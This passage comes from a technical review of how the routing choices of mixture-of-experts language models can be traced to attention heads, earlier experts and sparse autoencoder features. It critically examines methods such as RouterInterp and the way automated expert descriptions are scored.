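Li and colleagues also examined individual heads in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In OLMoE, the heads with the highest variance at the router of their own layer were mainly in layers 0 and 1. Many heads gave mostly negative scores. A few, such as head 15 in layer 7 and head 6 in layer 9, gave mostly positive ones. Head 1 in layer 0 gave both strongly positive and strongly negative scores.

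They then studied heads with identifiable functions, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, the sentence names Mary and John, then says John gave a drink to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work on the language model GPT-2 had found "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and raise its probability as the next token, and "negative name mover" heads, which attend to a name and lower its probability. Li and colleagues found both kinds in OLMoE with path patching, which measures how much the output changes when one replaces what a head sends along a particular path. The name movers include head 12 in layer 12 and heads 8, 10 and 11 in layer 13.

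At the sentence's last token, they split each head's output by source token and computed the variance of the contributions to the last router. The name movers had a clear influence through "Mary" and very little through the first "John". The negative name movers had more influence through the second "John". In general, heads with a known function in the task influenced the router more than heads without one.

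This is the closest the paper comes to a human-readable reason, along the lines of "the expert's score changed because a head copied the name Mary". But the variances for pairs of head and source token reach only about 0.0006, which corresponds to typical differences between experts of about 0.025 in the logit. The variances of the most influential expert layers are in the tenths. A difference as small as 0.025 can decide between two experts only if they are almost tied.

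The researchers also note that a map of these variances resembles a map of the heads' attention weights. Some resemblance is inevitable, because a head's contribution is proportional to its attention weight, so doubling the weight quadruples the variance. But some heads in early and middle layers had noticeable attention weights and little influence on the last router. So a high attention weight on a token does not establish that the token affected the choice of expert.

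### Why prediction differs from contribution

Other studies use correlations to look for the sources of routing choices. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between attention heads and expert selection and concludes that attention guides tokens towards suitable experts. That may be true, but a head and a router can both respond to the same property of a text without the router reading anything the head writes. For a given head and token, the decomposition can show whether the router reads the head's output, at least along the direct path.

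The difference is especially clear in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, where Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) measured how well a linear regression can predict a router's logits in OLMoE from lists of the experts selected at earlier layers. They took one token from each of several hundred Wikipedia passages, fitted the regression on 512 tokens and tested it on 256 others. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) for the router at layer 12, counting layers from 1.

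| Earlier layers used | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 0.647 |
| 8 | 0.663 |
| 11 | 0.665 |

The previous layer's selection accounts for most of the predictable variance, but older selections account for some more. Older selections added more in JetMoE, which selects two of eight experts. Using four earlier layers instead of one raised $R^2$ from 0.21 to 0.35 at layer 12 and from 0.14 to 0.34 at layer 20. The researchers had preregistered this comparison. A small neural network that saw only the most recent selection did hardly better than the linear regression, so the gain from older selections isn't merely due to the regression being too simple.

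Another result in the same study counts against concluding that the early experts influence the router at layer 12. Under equal compression, the list of selected experts gave an $R^2$ of 0.670, while the content of those experts' outputs gave 0.067. Compression explains some of the gap, because outputs with 2,048 dimensions lose much more in it than short lists do. But selected experts add only their outputs to the stream, so a later router has no access to the list. The list, which is the best predictor in the study, is therefore not a component that contributes to the logit.

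Earlier expert selections can predict later router logits without causing them because both depend on the same residual stream. The eight experts selected at layer 3 summarize what the stream contained there, and much of that content remains when the router at layer 12 reads the stream. The previous selection records only which experts one router chose, so older selections can supply some of what it omits. Li, Tahara and Sei say their results do not establish that the model has a causal memory of earlier routing. When they trained a policy to adjust the routing at layer 12 using earlier expert information, it did not reliably improve the model's predictions.

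Labzin and colleagues also showed that the part of the stream that is easiest to predict need not be the part that determines the router's choice. They predicted the centred router-visible part of OLMoE's stream at each layer from its state at the previous layer, varying how many dimensions they kept. With two dimensions, the prediction explained 70% of the variance but identified only 32% of the selected experts. With all 63, it explained 49% of the variance and identified 70% of the experts.

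Contributions account for a logit completely, but they can't be used to predict it, because one can compute them only after the model has processed the token up to that layer. Two components with the same contribution can also differ in how well their outputs predict the logit. For example, if a component adds exactly 1.5 to an expert's margin on every token, knowing its output doesn't help predict which tokens the expert will receive.

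### What a trace leaves unanswered

Tracing a routing choice to an earlier component shows which component wrote the signal, and so where to look next, but it doesn't show what the signal means. For example, Li and colleagues report where the influence of expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1 begins, where it peaks and which other expert it depends on. They do not describe the tokens expert 9 processes or the property of the text that its output represents.

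The source tokens are easier to read, but they are also easy to overinterpret. A head computes the value vector of the token "Mary" from the whole residual stream at that position, which by then also contains information from earlier words. The head may have passed on the name, its grammatical role, or the fact that it is the first name to appear in the sentence, and any of these would appear in the list as a contribution from "Mary".

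The decomposition also takes the attention weights and the selection of earlier experts as given. It doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another, or why expert 9 ran. We can apply the same method to the second question by splitting expert 9's own logit at layer 1. But an expert is a nonlinear function, so we can't split its output among the parts of its input in the same way. Each step back explains why a component ran, but not which part of its input led to its output. In the experiment with experts 9 and 14, for example, the method attributes the stripe from layer 4 entirely to expert 14, although the stripe vanishes without expert 9. Measuring such indirect effects requires intervening on the running model.

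We can interpret the contributions of the name mover heads only because other researchers had already worked out what such heads do. Most heads and experts have not been described this way, and a single component may write several unrelated properties to the stream at once. Its contribution to the margin is then the sum of the effects of those properties, and splitting the stream by component cannot separate them.

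## Tracing a choice to sparse dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the residual stream by direction instead of by the component that wrote to it, so it can separate properties that a single attention head or expert writes together. In a good dictionary, each direction corresponds to one property of the text.

### A logit as a sum over features

Suppose that someone has trained an SAE on the router's own input $x$. For each token, $x$ is then the sum of a fixed vector $b_{\text{pre}}$, the active features' activations $a_j$ times their decoder directions $d_j$, and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. Inserting this sum into the router logit gives

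$$\ell_e = \sum_j a_j\,(r_e \cdot d_j) + (r_e \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + b_e) + r_e \cdot \varepsilon$$

Each active feature contributes its activation times $r_e \cdot d_j$. The activation varies between tokens, but $r_e \cdot d_j$ depends only on the weights. The middle part is a constant for each expert, and the last part is the reconstruction error's contribution. The identity holds for any dictionary, even a useless one, because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features leave over. The identity is informative only if the error's contribution is small.

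For a choice between expert $e$ and its rival $q$, we replace $r_e$ with $r_e - r_q$ and $b_e$ with $b_e - b_q$. The following example has three active features and leaves out the constants.

| Feature | Activation | Dot product, chosen expert | Dot product, rival | Added to chosen expert's logit | Added to rival's logit | Added to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
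| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | 3.8 | 3.5 | +0.3 |

Feature 1 contributes 3.0 of the chosen expert's logit of 3.8, but it raises the rival's logit by the same amount, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. The router chose this expert because feature 2 favored it more strongly than feature 3 favored the rival.

Now suppose the reconstruction error contributes −0.4 to the margin. The real margin is then −0.1, so the router selects the rival, and the three features would explain a choice the router did not make. To measure how often this happens, one could run the router on the SAE's reconstruction instead of $x$ and count how often the selected experts change.

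### What the usual error figure leaves out

Researchers usually report an SAE's error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. FVU covers every dimension of the stream, but only $N-1$ directions can affect the choice between $N$ experts, or 31 out of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. If those 31 directions hold little of the variance, an SAE with an FVU of 5% could still lose most of the information the router uses.

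Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading the figure can be. They trained SAEs on ten dense models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. In the middle layers, extremely large activations on some tokens put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. The SAEs rebuilt that direction almost perfectly, which made the overall error look small. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, the error on everything else is approximately

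$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained. A router probably depends mostly on the rest to tell ordinary tokens apart.

The dominant direction also makes some features unstable. An SAE can rebuild it from several features that point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. For example, if $v$ is the dominant direction and $u$ is perpendicular to it, then

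$$10v = 5(v+u) + 5(v-u)$$

Suppose that $r_e - r_q$ has a dot product of 0 with $v$ and 0.4 with $u$. The two features then contribute +2 and −2 to the margin, although the vector they reconstruct contributes 0. A reader would see two strong reasons that cancel out, when both are artefacts of how the dictionary represents $v$.

Delisle and Tan found that such features vary with the random seed used in training. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set a feature to zero. In the five models with the clearest effect, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features reappeared in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with 47–63% of all features. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared to at least 73%.

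They did not test mixtures of experts, but Qwen3-30B-A3B has extreme activations of the same kind. One should check that a second dictionary also contains a feature before accepting it as the reason for a routing choice.

### RouterInterp's attribution

The most developed use of dictionary features to explain routing is RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues. It estimates how much each active feature $j$ supports the selection of expert $e$ by multiplying its activation by the dot product of its decoder direction and the gradient of the routing margin:

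$$c_{ej}(x) = a_j\, d_j \cdot \nabla_x m_e(x)$$

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises the margin fastest. If $x$ is the router's input, the margin is linear in $x$ as long as the rival stays the same, so the gradient is $r_e - r_q$. The formula then gives exactly the contributions in the last column of the example. The gradient becomes useful when something nonlinear, such as attention or normalisation, lies between the features and the router.

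A contribution belongs to one token. To describe an expert in general, Lasy and colleagues set negative contributions to zero, average the rest over the tokens the expert receives, and subtract the average over the tokens it doesn't:

$$S_{ej} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(c_{ej},0) \mid e \text{ selected}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\max(c_{ej},0) \mid e \text{ not selected}\right]$$

A feature that adds the same amount to the margin on every token has a score of zero. A feature that adds 0.6 on average when the router selects the expert and 0.1 otherwise has a score of 0.5.

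The averages make $S_{ej}$ unsuitable for explaining a single choice. If a feature adds 3 to the margin but is active on only one in a thousand of the expert's tokens, its score is at most 0.003. It may still be the whole reason the router sent one of those tokens to the expert. For a single token, the right quantities are the contributions $c_{ej}$, including negative ones. In the example above, a list of positive contributions would omit feature 3, whose negative contribution almost made the router choose the rival.

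Lasy and colleagues also assign each feature to at most one expert, preferring the highest score, and keep the best 45 features per expert, so the experts' lists don't overlap. However, gpt-oss-20b selects four experts for each token, so one feature can easily support several experts, but RouterInterp lists it under only one. The lists for a layer's 32 experts contain at most 1,440 features, or 1.1% of the dictionary. Lasy and colleagues also note that the score ignores the reconstruction error.

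### Two simpler ways to choose features

One alternative needs only the weights. It ranks features by the cosine similarity between the decoder direction $d_j$ and the router vector $r_e$. The other needs only the activations, and ranks features by how much more active they are when the router selects the expert:

$$\rho_{ej} = \mathbb{E}\left[a_j \mid e \text{ selected}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[a_j \mid e \text{ not selected}\right]$$

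Each measure leaves out one of the two factors in a feature's contribution. Cosine similarity leaves out activation, so it can favour a feature that points in the right direction but is almost never active. The activation difference leaves out direction, so it can favour a feature that is more active on the expert's tokens but has no effect on the margin, as feature 1 might in the example.

Lasy and colleagues compared the three criteria at five layers of gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they chose the top $n$ features, set all others to zero, and trained a linear probe to predict from the chosen features whether the router selected that expert. Attribution gave the best predictions at every layer and for every $n$. The activation difference came closest, and cosine similarity was clearly worse when $n$ was small. With many features, the accuracies of the three criteria converged, and accuracy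 rose only slowly beyond about 50 features.

Attribution did better than the activation difference, so taking the router's own weights into account helped. This is encouraging because a probe can exploit any correlation, which should favour a criterion based on correlation. But the activation difference also favours features with large absolute activations, even though a probe can rescale its inputs freely. Dividing each feature's difference by the feature's standard deviation would have made this criterion a stronger competitor to attribution.

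The comparison was probably also unfair to cosine similarity. The formula uses the whole router vector, including the part that all the router vectors of a layer share. A feature aligned with the shared part would rank highly for all 32 experts without helping to distinguish them. Centring the router vectors would remove this problem with no downside.

The probes' training data also included only tokens on which at least one of the $n$ features was active, so probes for different criteria had different training data.

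### The dictionaries describe the stream before attention

The SAEs that RouterInterp uses as dictionaries describe the residual stream as it enters a layer, before the attention block, but the router's input is the stream after attention has added its output. The public SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, which Andy Arditi released in September 2025, describe the stream at that earlier point. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary features, the *gpt-oss-20b* page labels one of them as describing the stream at the end of layer 11, which is the stream entering layer 12.

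The exact split of the logit therefore needs another term. With $h$ for the stream before attention and $h'$ for the stream after it, a dictionary for $h$ gives

$$\ell_e = \frac{(\gamma \odot r_e)\cdot\left(b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j a_j d_j + \varepsilon + \text{attention output}\right)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h')} + b_e$$

Lasy and colleagues use $x$ for both the SAE's input vector and the router's. They don't specify how the gradient crosses the attention block, which could happen in two ways.

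The gradient can skip the layer's attention and treat the features as direct inputs to the router. The contributions are then correct up to the normalisation, but the list omits whatever the layer's own attention heads add. For example, if one of these heads adds the information that a colon is part of a clock time, the list won't include that as a reason for the router's choice.

The gradient may instead pass through attention. A feature then also gets credit for changing the token's own query, key and value vectors, and therefore the heads' output. This approximates a nonlinear step linearly. The result is still incomplete, because the formula covers only features active on the token itself, while attention brings in information from earlier tokens, where other features are active.

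How much the missing term matters probably depends on the layer. In OLMoE, attention layers influence most routers less than expert layers do, but a single attention head can still determine which expert is chosen when the scores are close. Nobody has measured the missing term in the gpt-oss-20b layers that RouterInterp explains.

A second dictionary, trained on the attention output, could fill the gap. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on the attention outputs of Qwen3 models as well as the stream, and the same could be done for a mixture of experts. Since $h'$ is the sum of $h$ and the attention output, the logit would then split exactly into contributions from the features of both, plus two error terms instead of one.

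### Predicting the choice from active features

To find out how much information about routing the features contain, Lasy and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each expert on about a million tokens. Each regression predicts from the activations of all the SAE's features whether the router will select its expert. They calculate F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each expert and report the average as routing-prediction F1. Both models route each token to an eighth of their experts, so predicting "selected" for every token would score about 0.22.

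They compared the SAE with two other sparse descriptions of the stream. One keeps only the largest of the stream's coordinates, which they call neurons. The other does the same after rotating the stream onto its principal components. All three descriptions keep 128 numbers per token for gpt-oss-20b and 32 for OLMoE-1B-7B. Two simpler predictors look up which experts most often go with the current token, or with the current and previous tokens.

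| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.296 | 0.564 |
| Current and previous token | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| Principal components | 0.536 | 0.680 |
| Neurons | 0.586 | 0.666 |
| SAE features | 0.730 | 0.740 |

SAE features are the best predictors in both models, but their lead is much smaller in OLMoE. A table of token pairs already scores 0.633 there, so the features add only 0.107, compared with 0.374 in gpt-oss-20b.

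Using the same number of active entries doesn't make the comparison equal, because the SAE has 131,072 features to choose from and the residual stream has 2,880 coordinates. The choice of which 128 entries are active can carry about 1,460 bits in the SAE and 750 among the coordinates. But the version of the SAE with 64 active features can carry about 790 bits, close to the coordinates' 750, and it scored 0.685. The SAE's lead over the coordinates therefore doesn't come only from having more entries to choose from.

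The F1 scores measure how much of the router's choice can be predicted from a *sparse* description, which a person might be able to read. They don't test whether a linear readout can reproduce the choice. The router is itself a linear readout of its input, so a copy of it would score perfectly, but its readings mix many properties of the text, and a person can't interpret them.

The score is below 1 for several reasons, only some of which involve sparsity. The SAE reads the stream before attention. Each logistic regression also predicts its expert's selection separately, although selection depends on how the expert's logit compares with the others, so it would make mistakes even if given the expert's exact logit. And the features don't fully reconstruct the stream. A dense probe on the same pre-attention stream would share the first two limitations, so its lead over the SAE would show how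 much sparsity lowers the score. Lasy and colleagues report no such probe.

Accurate predictions also don't confirm the contributions from the formula, because each regression learns its own weight for each feature, and that weight can differ from $r_e \cdot d_j$. For gpt-oss-20b, the 32 regressions for one layer have about 4.2 million weights in total, while the layer's router has 92,160.

Lasy and colleagues also checked whether the regressions' probabilities ranked the experts in the same order as the router's. The average rank correlation was above 0.7 at layers 8, 12 and 20, but 0.41 at layer 16 and 0.26 at layer 4. The mean squared error between the two sets of probabilities was about 0.03, which is not low, although they describe it as uniformly low. The router's 32 probabilities add up to one, so guessing 1/32 for every expert would always give an error of 0.0303 or less. The regressions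 estimate the chance that the router selects each expert, which averages 1/8, whereas the router's probabilities average 1/32. Because the scales differ, only the rank correlation is informative.

### The failure at layer 16

The method works much worse at some layers of gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the results and reconstruction error for the SAE with 128 active features.

| Layer | FVU | SAE features | Neurons | Current and previous token |
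|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.519 | 0.535 |
| 8 | 0.077 | 0.702 | 0.638 | 0.511 |
| 12 | 0.137 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| 16 | 0.191 | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.406 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 0.789 | 0.630 | 0.411 |

At layer 16 the features score 0.439, well below the neurons and barely above the lookup table. With 64 active features, the score is 0.297. The neurons do about as well at this layer as elsewhere, so the stream contains information about the choice that the dictionary doesn't capture.

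Reconstruction is also worst at layer 16, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that poor reconstruction may be the bottleneck. That is plausible, and their result for 64 features is consistent with this, because that SAE has a higher error (0.232) and a lower score. Across the five layers, however, higher error goes with lower scores only when layer 16 is included. The correlation between FVU and F1 in the table is −0.29 with layer 16 and +0.87 without it. Layer 4 has by far the smallest error but the second-lowest score.

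Comparing layers 12 and 16 makes overall error an even less convincing explanation. At layer 12, the SAE with 64 active features has an FVU of 0.172 and a score of 0.685. At layer 16, the SAE with 128 active features has an FVU of 0.191 and a score of 0.439. A difference of 0.019 in FVU seems too small to account for a difference of 0.246 in score. The error at layer 16 may fall more heavily on the few directions that the router reads, or a dominant direction may make the FVU understate it. One could distinguish these possibilities by computing the error's contribution to the routing margins, $(r_e - r_q)\cdot\varepsilon$, with the gain and the divisor included.

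At layer 4, the SAE reconstructs the residual stream well but predicts routing only slightly better than pairs of tokens do. Some of the missing information may come from the layer's own attention block, whose output isn't in the SAE's input.

### How many features a choice depends on

The router's choice has a short explanation only if a few features account for most of it. To test this, Lasy and colleagues kept only some of the 128 active features for each token in gpt-oss-20b and set the rest to zero.

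| Features kept per token | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 | 0.260 | 0.185 | 0.089 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 0.380 | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.617 |
| 32 | 0.490 | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.414 | 0.749 |
| 128 | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

At layer 20, the score rises from 0.280 with one feature to 0.617 with eight and 0.789 with all 128, so eight features give most of the achievable accuracy. At layer 12, eight features predict the router's choice less well than a table of token pairs does, and it takes about 32 features to come near the full score.

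Some of the F1 scores for a single feature are below 0.22, the score from always predicting "selected". This is partly an effect of using F1. A logistic regression normally predicts selection only when its estimated probability is above 0.5. If the feature carries little information, the estimate is rarely that high for an expert that receives an eighth of the tokens. The regression then misses most of the tokens the expert receives, and F1 falls towards zero.

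Lasy and colleagues' experiment only partly supports their conclusion that routing depends on many distinct concepts. They appear to have kept the features with the largest activations, which are not necessarily the ones that matter for the choice. In the worked example, keeping only the most active feature would leave a margin of 0, although feature 2 alone favours the right expert. Choosing features by their contribution to the margin might produce much shorter explanations. SAEs can also split one property among several features, so 32 features may represent far fewer concepts.

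### Dictionaries at other points in the layer

The simplest remedy for the mismatch would be to train an SAE to reconstruct the router's own input, but there seems to be no published example of researchers using such an SAE to explain routing. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs with up to 128,000 features each for all layers of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* points out that it covers only the residual stream, and researchers usually train residual-stream SAEs on the stream between layers.

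Transcoders come closer because they read a layer's input, as the router does, but they use their sparse features to predict the layer's output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders with 32 active features on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to find out how many of the features just copy individual neurons inside the experts. With random initialisation, 15.8% of the features closely matched a neuron, and together these covered 25.6% of the layer's 131,584 neurons. When training started from the neurons' weights, the figures were 30.7% and 44.0%.

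The identity for router logits doesn't hold for a transcoder, because its decoder directions add up to the layer's output, not its input. The dot product of such a direction with a router vector is therefore not a contribution to this router's logit. One could still use the transcoder's activations to predict the selected experts, but that would be partly circular. A neuron affects the output only if the router selects its expert, so a feature that copies the neuron faithfully has to be inactive whenever the expert is. This means the transcoder must learn something about the routing to predict the output.

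An SAE can also describe the layer's output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million features on the outputs of three expert layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The output is a weighted sum over the selected experts, and an SAE's encoder is linear until it discards the smaller activations. The activation $f_i$ of an active feature, with encoder row $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, therefore splits exactly among the experts that produced it:

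$$f_i = \sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} g_j\, w_i \cdot E_j(x) + b_i$$

At layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its positive contributions on average, while the highest router weight averaged 23%. For more than half of the features in each layer, exactly one expert accounted for at least 20% of the feature's activation over the whole corpus. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model describe a sample of the features each expert dominates. The model judged 87% of the descriptions for expert 50 to be about Java development, compared with 2% for features from the other experts. Expert 72's features had two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical fitness.

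These descriptions concern what an expert writes after the router has chosen it. They also contain some information about routing, because expert 50 can only write Java features on tokens it receives. A reasonable guess is that the router sends it tokens because they are in Java code, but the split can't confirm this because it doesn't involve the router vectors or the competing experts.

The same algebra could connect features to the heads and experts that wrote them. For an SAE on the router's input, let $w_j$ be the encoder row of an active feature $j$. A component $z$ of the stream contributes $w_j \cdot (\gamma \odot z)/\mathrm{RMS}(h')$ to the feature's activation. Multiplying this by $(r_e - r_q)\cdot d_j$ gives the part of the margin that comes from $z$ through feature $j$. An explanation could then include both the property that favoured an expert and the component that wrote it.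 A component that wrote several properties would have a separate entry for each.

### Using the router to build a dictionary

Whereas RouterInterp uses features to predict experts, Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, asked whether knowing the experts helps to find features. Their NR-SAE gives each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects eight experts for a token, the method uses only those experts' dictionaries and describes each expert's output with up to four features from its dictionary.

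They compared this with three other arrangements that use the same number of active features. In two, the choice of dictionary depends on the expert's rank among the eight selected, so one dictionary is used for whichever expert ranks first, another for the second, and so on. The third keeps 128 dictionaries but reassigns them to experts at random for every text sequence. The table shows the share of variance explained after training on ten million tokens. The dictionaries receive the expert's output in the "rebuilding" column and the input shared by all the experts in the "predicting" column.

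| Arrangement | Rebuilding outputs | Predicting outputs from input |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per rank, same total size | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per rank, same size per dictionary | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Random assignment | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The dictionaries tied to experts did best in both tasks with each of three random seeds. The very low score for random assignment in the prediction task is unsurprising, because all eight dictionaries receive the same input, and that input doesn't identify which expert's output each one has to predict. The comparisons with dictionaries by rank are more informative, and they show an advantage of 0.038 to 0.085 for the dictionaries tied to experts.

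Part of that advantage follows from the architecture. Each expert's final matrix has only 704 columns, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions. Knowing the expert therefore narrows where its output can lie, whether or not the expert specialises in anything. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that they haven't measured how much of the advantage this explains. They also tested only one layer, had looked at the evaluation data while developing the method, and didn't examine whether people can understand the features.

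Their result helps with building dictionaries but provides little support for feature-based explanations of routing. Experts have different weights, so knowing which expert ran should help to describe its output even if no dictionary captures why the router chose it.

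## How often the features give a readable reason

A list of contributions to a routing margin identifies features by number, such as "feature 41223". It becomes a reason only once someone describes the features in words, and the descriptions are useful only if they help a reader tell the expert's tokens from other tokens. With RouterInterp, Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe every expert in several layers of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, then tested how well a second model could recognise each expert's text from its description.

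### From features to a description

For each expert, RouterInterp takes the 45 features with the highest attribution scores and collects short passages in which each feature is active. It sorts these passages into two sets, according to whether the router selected the expert for the token on which the feature is active. Claude Sonnet 5 receives both sets for all 45 features, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a single description of when the router selects the expert.

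The passages without the expert are included because one feature rarely determines the router's choice by itself. For example, a feature for opening brackets might be active on every bracket, while the expert receives only brackets that follow a function name in Python code. Comparing passages with and without the expert can reveal this. The model's instructions are to merge features that show the same pattern, describe contexts instead of listing tokens, avoid catch-all phrases such as "technical text", and say so if there is no specific pattern.

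Lasy and colleagues print the result for one randomly chosen expert, number 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. According to the description, the router selects it in four kinds of context:

- injuries and medical conditions, such as "bruised" and word fragments like "haemat"
- code, mathematics, scientific notation, legal citations and medical terminology, including their punctuation
- the last part of brand names and technical terms
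- electronic components, such as diodes, resistors and rectifiers

Three of these are specific enough to check against a new passage. The entry that starts with code would match most technical writing, and the prompt forbids such catch-alls.

More features make the descriptions better but longer. Going from 25 to 45 features per expert added about 90 tokens to the average description and 0.03 to the score described below. The researchers estimate that using 200 features would make descriptions several times longer without a comparable gain.

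### Scoring the descriptions

To test a description, Lasy and colleagues gave it to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, together with 100 new passages. In 15 of the passages, the router had selected the expert for at least one token, and the researchers highlighted those tokens. In the other 85, where the router had never selected the expert, the researchers highlighted a similar number of random tokens. Luna rated from 0 to 4 how well at least one highlighted token matched the description in its context. Ratings of 2 or more counted as "yes".

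The explanation score is the F1 of these answers, averaged over experts. A scorer that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} \approx 0.26$$

A useless description can therefore score 0.26. The table shows the average explanation scores for RouterInterp and two other methods. The method of Herbst and colleagues describes each expert from the passages where its output is largest, and the other method lists the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert.

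| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Token list | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The token list is a weak baseline because the tokens an expert receives most often are mostly words that are common everywhere. Zhuo and colleagues found this with expert 72 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose list was dominated by "the", "and" and "of". The list became more informative when they removed the five most common function words and ranked the remaining tokens by how much information each gives about whether the expert is used. Such a list would have been a fairer baseline for RouterInterp.

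Other comparisons are more informative because a language model writes every description and only the evidence differs. These figures are for gpt-oss-20b, and RouterInterp's come from the dictionaries with 64 active features.

| Evidence for the description | Precision | Recall | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.417 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.417 |
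| Passages grouped by feature (RouterInterp) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.495 |

For an expert with RouterInterp's average precision and recall, the scorer would answer "yes" for about 20 of the 100 passages, and about 10 of those answers would be correct. It would miss 5 of the 15 passages in which the router used the expert. Descriptions based on the passages with the highest router scores are too broad. With them, the scorer would answer "yes" for about 40 passages and be correct on about 12. Descriptions based on token pairs miss more of the expert's passages than RouterInterp's do and also produce more false alarms.

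### Do better features give better descriptions?

Lasy and colleagues attribute RouterInterp's advantage to the dictionary features. But in their results for the dictionaries with 128 active features, descriptions are worse at the layers where the features predict routing better. They should be better at those layers if the features help because they capture what the router responds to.

| gpt-oss-20b | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
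|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing-prediction F1 | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |
| Explanation score | 0.531 | 0.509 | 0.456 | 0.516 | 0.448 |

The correlation between the two rows is −0.77, or −0.21 for the dictionaries with 64 active features. Five layers are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one. Layer 16 has the second-best descriptions of the five layers, even though its dictionary misses much of what determines the choice.

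The researchers suggest that writing and scoring the descriptions may hide the effect of dictionary quality. Alternatively, the features may help mainly by sorting an expert's passages into varied groups, which gives the explainer a wider range of the expert's inputs. Other ways of sorting might then work equally well. One could test this by grouping the passages by overall similarity with an ordinary text-embedding model, and giving the explainer the same number of groups and contrasting examples. If the scores were the same, RouterInterp's descriptions would still be useful, but their scores would not be evidence that the router chooses experts because of those features.

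### The human check

Lasy and colleagues also checked whether people judge the passages the same way as the language model that scores them. Two people and the model each decided whether 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, matched their descriptions. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of the passages, and people agreed with the model on 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between people and the model. Each value is uncertain by about 0.15, so the data don't show which is higher.

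This supports using a language model as the scorer. It doesn't test whether the descriptions are correct, because people can agree that a passage matches a description even when the description is wrong. The two people disagreed on about one passage in five, which suggests that some descriptions are too vague to apply consistently.

### Why another method reports scores above 0.8

Herbst and colleagues report much higher scores for their own method. They had Gemini 3 Flash write a label of 3 to 12 words for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts' labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded 0.9.

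Part of the difference comes from the proportion of positive examples. Their test has ten positive and ten negative examples per expert, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67. A label that matches 80% of the positive examples and wrongly matches 20% of the negative ones has an F1 of 0.80 with ten of each, but 0.55 with 15 positive and 85 negative examples.

The positive examples are also easier. Herbst and colleagues divided 2 million tokens into sequences of 32 and kept the 40 sequences in which the expert's weighted output was largest. They used 20 to write the label and 10 to test it. The test therefore covers only the top 0.06% of sequences, although the average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens. Finally, their scoring prompt allows a rough fit between the label and the highlighted tokens, while the prompt for RouterInterp requires a match to a specific context.

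When Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions written by this method on more ordinary passages, the average score for OLMoE was 0.31. The descriptions for 19% of the experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

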